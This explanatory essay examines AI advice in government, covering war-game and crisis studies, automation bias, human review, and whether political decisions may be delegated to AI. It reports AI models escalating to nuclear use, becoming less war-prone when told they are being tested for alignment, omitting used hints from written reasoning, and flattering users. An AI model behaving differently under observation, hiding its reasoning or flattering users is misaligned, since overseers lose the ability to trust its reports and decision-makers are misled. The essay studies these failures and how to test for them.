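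Good behaviour in one kind of decision did not carry over to others. Gemini was relatively restrained in crises but declined to cooperate with arms control agreements 69% of the time. That figure should be interpreted cautiously because the only choices were to cooperate or not. When the researchers reran a few arms control prompts with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions.

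### Models and students in the same crises

Few studies compare AI models with people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four exercises from American university courses, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. Each group of students represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from a short menu. Six models received the same background material and menus.

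In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. That is about what random guessing would achieve, since each menu had three to six options and a random pick would match the students 17% to 33% of the time.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis grows more complicated. Two features of the study's design could also explain why agreement was lower in the second round. First, the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, but the published prompt asked the models for both rounds in a single reply, so the models were apparently not responding to the same events as the students. Second, the wildfire exercise had the highest agreement but only one round, so it raised the first-round figures and not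 the second.

Agreement with the students doesn't show that advice is good, and the students were not officials. The models' explanations are more informative. Every model's most common main argument was to avoid escalation and keep the situation stable, at 34% to 38% of explanations, and the models seldom reasoned in openly adversarial terms. One of the six models was GPT-5.2, which reached tactical nuclear use in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. The classroom exercise offered actions such as summits, sanctions and surveillance, and the models were not told that hesitating would lead to annihilation. A reassuring explanation in a calm exercise is poor evidence of what a model will recommend under pressure. A model that rarely considers hostile motives could also misread a hostile government.

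### Newer models, and models told they are being tested

Newer models have since replaced all those in Payne's games, the student comparison and the nuclear benchmark. The most recent test, Chupilkin's *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (September 2026), covers 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, though these too now have successors. Chupilkin asked each model to act as a leader considering a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The prompt described the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost each as low or high. The model then rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100.

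The average was 20.7. Chupilkin then added "You are tested for alignment with human values" to the start of the prompt. The average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to go to war.

The sentence also changed which factor most affected the answers. The chance of success mattered most for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths mattered most for 12 models with it. This was mainly because success and public support counted for less. There was no clear evidence that civilian deaths counted for more across the models as a group.

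Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceptive. The sentence mentions human values, so a model may have treated it as an instruction to consider them, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of being tested. Either way, a ministry that announces its safety test may approve an adviser that behaves differently in daily use. The ministry should run the same scenarios with and without the announcement, and hide some of them among routine work.

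Adding the sentence to every real question could make an adviser ignore the facts. With the sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 26.8 to 0.06, so it gave almost the same answer whatever the facts were. That is defensible when the proposal is to attack another country, but an adviser that responded this way when its own country was under attack would be useless.

### Testing smaller tasks

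Pozniak and Sania searched for research that evaluates AI on foreign policy. They screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts of papers published between 2018 and April 2026, and found 12 relevant papers. Five dealt with real foreign policy, including the studies by Rivera and Lamparth. The other seven used strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization.

Twelve is an undercount, since the list omits Payne's study, which appeared two months before the search ended, and an earlier foreign-policy benchmark by Jensen and colleagues that Pozniak and Sania themselves cite. Governments may also run secret evaluations. Even if the true number were several times higher, it would be very small for a field in which a mistake could start a war.

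Their proposal is to stop asking whether a model is "good at foreign policy" and to test specific tasks within a ministry's work, with a human official responsible for putting the results together. They give five examples:

| Task | What the system produces | What testers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the actors | Each side's interests and constraints | Missing actors, sources, stated uncertainty |
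| Detecting signs of escalation | A risk assessment with evidence | Calibration, false alarms, resistance to deception |
| Generating options | A menu of policies | Legality, trade-offs, peaceful alternatives |
| Reviewing draft agreements | Flagged clauses and obligations | Accurate citations, handling of ambiguity |
| Monitoring compliance | A report on whether each side is keeping its word | Consistency over time, handling of conflicting sources |

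Several of these tasks have answers that can be checked, even when the crisis as a whole does not. To test the second, for example, examiners could take the files from an old crisis, disguise the countries and add a forged cable saying that the troops are going home. They could then check whether the system lowers its estimate of the danger and whether it warns that the cable has only one source. To test the third, they could count how often the menu includes a concession, which Payne's models never chose. Pozniak and Sania also want testers to compare officials working alone, the model alone and the two together, because a ministry needs to know whether the system improves on what its officials already do.

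They acknowledge that better tests could also help governments build systems for coercion or deception, and suggest restricting access to the most sensitive tests. Testing tasks separately can also miss faults that appear only when the tasks are combined. GPT-5.2 could have passed a test of reviewing draft agreements that gave no sign of how it would behave on the nineteenth turn of a crisis it was losing. Ministries would still need full-length crisis games, preferably with officials in some of the roles and with rules that allow both sides to reach a settlement.

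## Giving the advice to a human who must decide

Even after thorough testing, a leader may have ten minutes to read an AI system's advice and no way of repeating the analysis. Tretter (2025), in *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts*, warns that such advice can create an illusion of certainty and the impression that there is no alternative. A bare recommendation encourages both. A fuller brief on closing British schools in March 2020 might have contained the following:

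| Part of the brief | Content |
|---|---|
| Options | Close all schools; close them but bring in children at risk; wait a week |
| Assumptions | Closure cuts the reproduction number by 10% to 20%; families don't replace school with shared childcare |
| Strongest case against closing | Children at little risk from the virus lose months of schooling, and teachers stop seeing those in danger at home |
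| Uncertainty | The reproduction number is near one, but could be above or below it |
| What would change the advice | Evidence that the epidemic is already shrinking, or growing too fast for closure to reverse |

The last row can be more precise. If closure cuts the reproduction number by 20%, it turns growth into decline only when that number starts between 1 and 1.25 (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). With a 10% cut, the upper limit is 1.11. Ministers who knew these limits would also know which new estimate to ask for.

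The brief should also state how many runs of the system favoured each option, since models often answer the same crisis question differently.

### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

A leader may also want to know why the system gave its advice. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, the inability to find this out.

One problem is secrecy. A company may refuse to disclose its training data or the standing instructions it gives the model, and a government may classify its own. A ministry can address much of this by writing a contract that requires disclosure or access for inspectors.

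Another is lack of expertise. Even if the supplier hands over everything, the cabinet office might have nobody who can understand it. The government would then need to hire or train people who can.

The third is the complexity of the model. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that were set during training rather than chosen by a person. Its makers can read all of them and still be unable to explain most of its answers. Publishing the model would end much of the secrecy but would not reduce this complexity.

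### A plausible explanation may be the wrong one

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not what it had done. The researchers' method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model is old now, but a policy recommendation is far more complicated than a sum.

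Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easier to read than the model's internal workings, but it can be incomplete. Another Anthropic team slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In a policy question, the hint might be a phrase that reveals what the minister wants to hear.

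A model's written reasoning is still worth reading because it can expose a false assumption. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found in 2025 that models struggle to hide their reasoning when a task is so hard that they have to reason in writing. But reasoning that looks sound doesn't prove that the model used it to reach its answer.

Officials can test the reason an AI model gives for its advice without looking inside the model. Suppose the model recommends against sanctions, citing high gas prices. Officials can change the prices in the input to low ones and run the model 20 more times. If it still recommends against sanctions every time, gas prices were not decisive. If the advice changes when they delete a sentence saying that the minister opposes sanctions, that sentence is a more likely cause.

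Explanations don't reliably help people catch mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites later work showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem. A minister's staff can quickly check a link to a table of hospital admissions, but not three paragraphs on why a foreign government is bluffing.

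### The Swedish prime minister's second opinion

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion". According to Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role*, which reproduces a Guardian report, he asked them what others had done and whether his government should "think the complete opposite". Critics included Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, who objected that such systems reflect the views of the people who build them.

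A later study partly supports that objection. Before the 2026 Swedish election, researchers had six models generate roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, then compared the texts with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models were usually near the centre and favoured no single party. Only Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, differed markedly, on migration, crime and gender. A prime minister could easily mistake the centre for neutrality, but it is also a political position.

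A model that is centrist on average can still flatter each user. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested five AI assistants and found that the assistants judged an argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it. The assistants also often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. This was partly because models are trained on human ratings, and raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. Newer models may do this less, but a ministry should test for it.

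Officials can test whether a model is repeating the prime minister's views by submitting the same question in two versions, one saying that he favours a tax cut and one saying that he opposes it. If the model recommends the cut in 18 of 20 runs of the first version and 6 of 20 of the second, much of its advice reflects the view attributed to him. Kristersson's question about the complete opposite was a good one because it asked for an argument against his own view, but a model will usually supply such an argument whether or not a good one exists.

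Tavares (2025), who runs a company that offers AI policy analysis, argues in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy* that leaders need purpose-built systems with verified data and a record that users can check. A record would help users check facts, but a purpose-built system that relies on a language model could still flatter them.

Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026) reports that Swedish government employees lost access to the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude on 26 October 2026 because of concerns about data security. Staff may still use Microsoft's Copilot, and some can reach ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026). The restriction protects confidential information but doesn't address flattery or over-reliance. Kristersson remains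 in office after parliament re-elected him on 30 November, according to B.T.'s *Ulf Kristersson er blevet valgt som statsminister* (2026).

### How people respond to wrong advice

People can trust a machine too much or too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated systems contributed to three deaths. Too little trust can take the form of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

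To test how people use advice, Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

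The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among people with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

Switching isn't always a mistake, though. In the practice rounds, people correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to follow an extensively tested adviser. The study is therefore a better measure of willingness to take advice than of automation bias.

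Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. They compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young people from the earlier study who had attended university. Across all trials in these rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the others 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

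Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates algorithm aversion. The civilian figure is based on 1,592 trials, close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% ≈ 1,580), so it seems to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change.

Cadets were about twice as likely to switch when the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible response. They had also received training in AI and military decisions, but the study can't show that the training caused this response, because cadets differ from civilians in other ways and the civilians took part three years earlier.

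*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar experiment, a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, while the others averaged 84.9%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the doctors who were given errors scored about 62% on the other three. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

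An earlier trial found the opposite problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors diagnosed cases, and those given access to a language model did not do significantly better than those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who used conventional resources. Many of the doctors with access evidently failed to benefit from good advice.

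### When review adds errors

A reviewer who misses bad advice and also rejects good advice can make decisions worse. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 10 of 200 cases. The reviewer catches 30% of those errors, which removes 3, but also overturns 5% of the 190 sound recommendations, which adds 9.5. The expected number of errors rises from 10 to 16.5.

In general, if *e* is the adviser's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of sound advice that the reviewer overturns, review reduces errors only if

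*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

When *e* is 5%, *c* must be more than 19 times *f*. A reviewer who overturns 5% of sound advice would therefore need to catch more than 95% of the errors. A reviewer who catches only 30% of the errors must overturn less than 1.6% of the sound advice. The table shows what happens when each number changes.

| Adviser's errors in 200 cases | Errors caught | Sound advice overturned | Errors after review |
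|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 5% | 16.5 |
| 10 | 60% | 5% | 13.5 |
| 10 | 30% | 1% | **8.9** |
| 10 | 60% | 1% | **5.9** |
| 60 | 30% | 5% | **49** |

Doubling the share of errors the reviewer catches isn't enough to make the reviewer helpful overall here, but reducing how often the reviewer overturns sound advice is. The last row shows that the same reviewer helps when the adviser is worse. As AI advisers improve, a reviewer who doesn't improve will eventually do more harm than good.

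This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If following wrong advice could start a war, and rejecting sound advice only delays a treaty, catching the 3 errors may justify adding the 9.5. Here review is worthwhile if following wrong advice is more than 3.2 times as harmful as rejecting sound advice (9.5 ÷ 3).

### Green's critique of human oversight

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid decisions that are "solely" automated, some give officials discretion to override the algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to oversee algorithms well, which they mostly can't do. An agency can technically comply with a ban on solely automated decisions by giving a person a token role. Discretion often makes decisions worse. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to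 be correct at three times the actual rate, and American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. As for meaningful oversight, people keep deferring to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to check them.

Green also objects that these policies make bad systems look safe. Officials who would never let a faulty algorithm decide alone will accept it if a human signs off, and that human then takes the blame for a system that senior people chose. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a program that predicts reoffending, partly because the judge in the case would have passed the same sentence without it. Green replies that there is no reason to use a tool that only informs decisions people would have reached anyway. The same objection applies to a prime minister who asks an AI for a second opinion.

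One reply to Green is that much of the evidence comes from unrealistic experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and were often in a hurry. The studies that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias or none. This is a fair criticism of the laboratory evidence, but the police officers and judges Green discusses were doing their real jobs.

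The West Point results suggest that some groups resist wrong advice better than others, although the doctors in Pakistan had training too. A stronger reply is that some errors do more harm than others, so a reviewer who increases the number of mistakes may still prevent the worst ones.

Officials may also override advice because their priorities differ, even when they see no error in it. A minister may accept every forecast about closing schools but still reject the recommendation because she gives more weight to children's welfare. Green mostly discusses officials who apply policy to individuals, such as judges and social workers, whereas a cabinet decides what the policy should be.

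Green's alternative, institutional oversight, doesn't remove the human. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. This process is too slow once a crisis has begun and difficult when the evidence is secret, so a government would have to complete it in advance and publish what it could. It also wouldn't cover a leader who uses a chatbot on his own phone, because no agency decided to adopt the chatbot.

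### Improving the review

Several changes to the review could raise the share of errors caught or protect more of the sound advice.

**Deciding before seeing the advice.** In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had participants decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but people disliked the ones that worked best. Deciding first does not remove the problem, since participants in both aircraft studies did so and some still switched to wrong answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before they saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then moved their estimate across a clinical threshold, which corrected an error 29 times and created one 38 times. Ministers could write down a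 provisional choice and their main reason before opening the brief, so that they at least notice when the advice changes their minds.

**An independent second system.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the trial can't separate the effect of the signal from that of the accuracy figure.

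A second system can reduce errors even if the reviewer is no better at spotting them. Suppose it flags 30 of the 200 cases, including 8 of the 10 errors, and the reviewer looks only at those. She catches 30% of the 8 errors, which removes 2.4, and wrongly overturns 5% of the 22 correct cases, which adds 1.1. The total falls from 10 to 8.7, whereas reviewing all 200 cases raised it to 16.5. This works only if the second system makes different mistakes from the first, so it should come from another developer and use different sources where possible.

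A leader can assign a language model to argue against a recommendation. Khan and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024, when two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. However, the stories settled which answer was right, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Few arguments about a war can be settled by quotation. Assigning a person as the critic also has a weakness. Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than people assigned to play devil's advocate. A leader should therefore hear from an official who really opposes the recommendation, or use a model if there isn't one.

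**Planted errors.** People are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, participants searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Planting false recommendations among real ones makes errors less rare and lets the ministry measure how many the reviewer catches. If she catches 6 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, so a small test gives only a rough estimate. Expecting more errors may also make her reject sound advice more often, so the ministry should measure that too. It should run these tests in exercises, or remove each planted error before anyone can act on it.

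Extra time helps decision-makers only if they use it to check the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate at which experts accepted wrong advice stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but their errors were larger. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review that found people are especially likely to skip checking when they have a lot on their minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A brief should therefore put the evidence for its most doubtful assumption where the reader can check it in a minute or two. If the decision can wait a day, the brief should say so and estimate the harm from waiting.

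## Deciding which political judgements may be delegated

A human reviewer who is worse than the system she reviews can add more errors than she removes. If AI advisers keep improving, a government might eventually get better decisions by letting a system make some of them. The government might still lack the right to do that, and philosophers have argued about versions of this question since Plato proposed that the wise should rule.

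### The case for letting AI decide

Supporters of delegation usually start with the weaknesses of human judgement. In a well-known study, eight Israeli judges approved about 65% of parole applications just after a meal break and far fewer just before the next one. Critics replied that the order of the cases was not random, so hunger may not be the reason. The evidence that elections encourage short-sighted policy is stronger. Healy and Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparing for disasters, although a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to prepare too little, and an AI system, which doesn't stand for election, does not.

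McEvoy's *Political Machines*, a paper in the journal *Moral Philosophy and Politics*, turns evidence of this kind into an argument:

1. Officials owe the public the best available method of deciding, as well as their best efforts.
2. Human judgement suffers from many biases that are hard to identify or counter.
3. AI systems make reliably accurate judgements even in fields such as politics, where events follow no stable pattern that people could learn from experience.
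4. So if engineers build an ethically sound system, governments will have a moral obligation to consult it.

As Vera Hoyos and Cárdenas Marín (2025) note in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Political Decision-Making*, the obligation holds only if the AI is ethical. It is also only an obligation to consult the AI, so the argument supports AI advice but not AI decisions. The third premise is the weakest. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas usually matched or beat human experts, but mainly in medicine and psychology, where researchers could check later who had been right. AI forecasters now match the best people on questions that resolve within months, but a question like "Should the country accept more refugees?" does not resolve that way.

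In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to have any power over them used competently, and that universal suffrage violates this right. He would limit the vote to people with enough political competence. He concedes that reasonable people could object to this, but considers it less unjust than rule by the incompetent. If an AI system became more competent than any electorate, the same principle would seem to favour the system.

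Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, defends delegating some policymaking to AI. The premises are that a society should adopt the policies that best serve its own fundamental values, and that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in some areas. Sætra asks readers to imagine a society that discovers a "magical decision box". People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it outperforms human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it does this. Sætra thinks the society should use the box, and that it could also use a man-made system if citizens set the goals democratically, a council supervised the system and there was a backup in case it failed.

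Sætra assumes that the AI system works, and says the argument is void if AI never becomes that good. In a later podcast interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says every government mixes technocracy with democracy but advises against going "all out".

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the society should adopt the box's policies, which an elected parliament could do by voting for them. Making the box's output binding matters only when parliament would have voted against it. In those cases, parliament may be mistaken, or it may have noticed something important that nobody included in the box's goals.

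According to *The Perfect Politician* (Lechterman, 2024), leading theories in political philosophy suggest that democracy may become obsolete if AI can secure better outcomes. Anyone troubled by this needs a reason to support democracy that doesn't depend on it making better decisions than AI.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

An algocracy is a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions, even if officials still sign them. Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms, he argues, reduces both participation and understanding, so it threatens legitimacy even when the decisions are good.

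Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. Books may sit beside kitchen appliances, and workers can't find anything unless the algorithm plots their route. They know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't follow or question how the system works. Danaher argues that knowing the purpose isn't enough when a government uses such a system to coerce people, because citizens must be able to examine the factors behind its decisions.

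Danaher accepts that results matter too, so he doesn't want governments to dismantle these systems. An understaffed tax office may catch far more evasion with an algorithm, possibly with less bias. He looks for ways to keep people involved, but doubts that any one would be enough. If the law requires human review, most citizens will depend on the few experts who can understand the algorithm. If everyone has a personal AI assistant to explain official systems, people may simply defer to the assistant. Such assistants have become common since Danaher wrote, which makes the idea more practical, but their explanations can be fluent and wrong.

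Sætra replies that politicians already rely on economists whose reasoning they can't follow, and judge the economists by their results. Danaher answers that this dependence is a compromise nobody should cherish, and that data mining could make it worse. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues instead that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads governments to violate the public's rights and their own obligations to the public, and that these standards do not apply to algorithms in quite the same way.

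How much people need to understand about an AI system seems to depend on the decision. A town can judge a flood-warning system by its record, but a woman whose disability benefit has stopped needs more than that. Even if the system is right 99% of the time, she needs to know which fact counted against her to find out whether she is in the other 1%.

### Knowing best and having the right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2007), raises an objection that would apply even to a system everyone understood. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this gives those people the right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more than her patient about his appendix, but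 her right to remove it comes mainly from his consent.

In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund argues that experts do not gain a right to rule by being right. If being right were enough, Catholics could rule everyone else so long as their doctrine was true. Non-Catholics would not accept this, and the argument is no better when applied to economists.

Most people never consented to their government either, so Estlund needs another standard. He proposes that a justification for power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. This excludes people who are crazy or vicious, but includes many who are mistaken. Fairness alone can't justify democracy, because tossing a coin would also give everyone an equal chance of influencing the result. A democratic law has authority because the procedure tends to do better than chance and people with very different views can accept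 it. A jury's verdict has authority for similar reasons, so a jailer must not free a prisoner because he thinks the jury was wrong, even if he is right.

In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan responds that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thinks Estlund's standard comes close to assuming that democracy is right. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's would be fatal to democracy as well.

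In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund argues against giving educated people extra votes because they may share biases that outweigh the benefits of their education. It is debatable whether this objection applies when the expert is a machine. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, maintains that the most popular objections to rule by experts don't apply to AI. A machine does not, for instance, belong to a social class. But it has developers and training data, and citizens can reasonably disagree about which machine is wise. *Authority and Expertise* argues similarly that even citizens who each have reason to obey a human expert may have reason to obey different ones. AI models differed widely on what share of Spain's social budget should go to pensions, so pensioners and young workers would have good reason to prefer different models.

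*Estlund on Epistocracy* objects that the argument doesn't rule out every form of rule by experts. People who disagree about pensions may well agree on which system best predicts when a river will flood.

### Goals that change along the way

Sætra would have people choose society's goals and AI work out how to reach them. This might make it easier for people to take part in politics, since they wouldn't need to understand tax law to debate what is fair.

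This assumes that people can settle their goals first. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials generally can't, because they find out how much they care about one value compared with another only when they have to choose between actual policies. In March 2020, an AI system could not have worked out whether to close schools from a general wish to slow the epidemic and protect children, because few people had ever had to weigh those goals against each other. Ministers had to work out their priorities while choosing a policy.

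A system could act by itself until it met a conflict that its instructions didn't cover, then hand the choice back. But it would first have to recognise that the conflict was new and important, which also takes political judgement.

Others value the process of deciding for its own sake. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* argues that people can understand themselves better through an AI's account of their collective will, but that making this account binding would take away their power and responsibility. Donahue objects that under rule by experts, human or AI, a people has too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement. For example, if a machine had ordered a country to abolish slavery, its citizens could not take credit for recognising that slavery was wrong. But the enslaved people would probably have preferred to be free sooner, and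 moral achievement is a weak reason to leave a grave injustice in place.

### Voters, courts and central banks

Voters could answer Estlund's question by authorising a system in a referendum or through parliament. Its authority would come from their vote, much as the surgeon's comes from her patient's consent. Voters would also need to be able to withdraw that authority. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* warns that a superintelligent adviser's authority would become unconditional, because nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgement. The right to withdraw authority would also be hard to use if the officials who used to make the decision had left and nobody else knew how to make it.

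Governments already delegate some decisions. The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%, and a committee of nine people sets interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter. The Treasury can take control of interest rates in extreme economic circumstances.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law, which deals with agencies that know more than the Congress that created them and may drift from their purpose. Caputo writes about using AI to govern AI, but the rules could apply to other delegations:

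- Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.
- Congress must be extremely explicit if it delegates a question of major importance.
- The agency must consider the evidence and give its true reasons, so that a court can check the process without being expert in the subject.
- The agency must let the public comment on proposed rules.

Caputo adds that some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might need to stay under human design or close human instruction.

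These comparisons support limited delegation, but they fail in several ways. A court can compare an agency's stated reasons with its files and question its officials, whereas a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer. Caputo hopes research will eventually reveal more about why AI systems act than anyone can learn about human officials. A supplier can replace a model overnight without anyone voting on it, while a central banker remains the same person throughout her term. The nine people on the Bank's committee can disagree in public, but nine copies of one model might all make the same mistake. Judges decide cases slowly enough for an appeal to correct a bad rule before it affects many people, but an AI system could apply the rule to a million people in an afternoon.

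Even delegation to human experts is disputed. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws they administer. According to Caputo, the Court did so because it thought agencies had too much autonomy and too little oversight.

### What citizens accept

In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, which Lechterman describes, more than 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. So did about half of Europeans, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Some respondents may have supported the idea only because they disliked their politicians.

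Starke and Lünich's *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020) separates advice from decisions. In an online experiment, 572 people evaluated EU decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by politicians and AI together. They considered politicians alone the most open to citizens' participation. They rated politicians working with AI no differently from politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results. They tended to regard decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate.

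Both studies predate ChatGPT, but more recent evidence also suggests that people are wary of giving AI a large role. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch told a representative sample of 1,850 Germans about public discussions run with the help of either AI or people. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected the discussions to be worse. Similarly, the people who discussed Consult with Nesta accepted it partly because it makes no decisions.

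People therefore seem to accept AI advice more readily than AI decisions, although few of these studies compare the two directly. Even majority support in a survey would not authorise a government to delegate, because respondents are reacting to a brief description and can't withdraw their approval if the system performs badly.

### Four questions to ask before delegating

The arguments so far suggest four questions about any decision that a government might delegate:

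- Can people reverse it before it does serious harm? If not, the right to revoke the system's authority may come too late.
- Do people agree on the goal? If not, the system will be settling a dispute that citizens should settle themselves.
- Can outsiders measure whether the decisions work? If not, the system can't earn trust through its record, as Sætra's box does.
- How much does it affect basic rights? The more it does, the more each person needs to be able to understand and challenge the decision.

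A good answer to one question shouldn't make up for a bad answer to another. If a system's decisions were easy to measure but imposed a goal that half the country rejected, measuring them better would not solve the problem.

| | Flood warning | Tax rate | Declaration of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible? | A false alarm is, a missed flood isn't | Mostly, at the next budget | No |
| Agreed goal? | Largely | No | Seldom |
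| Measurable? | Yes, within days | Revenue is, fairness isn't | Not reliably |
| Effect on basic rights | Small, unless people have to leave | Moderate | Extreme |
| What to delegate | Issuing warnings | Small adjustments at most | Nothing |

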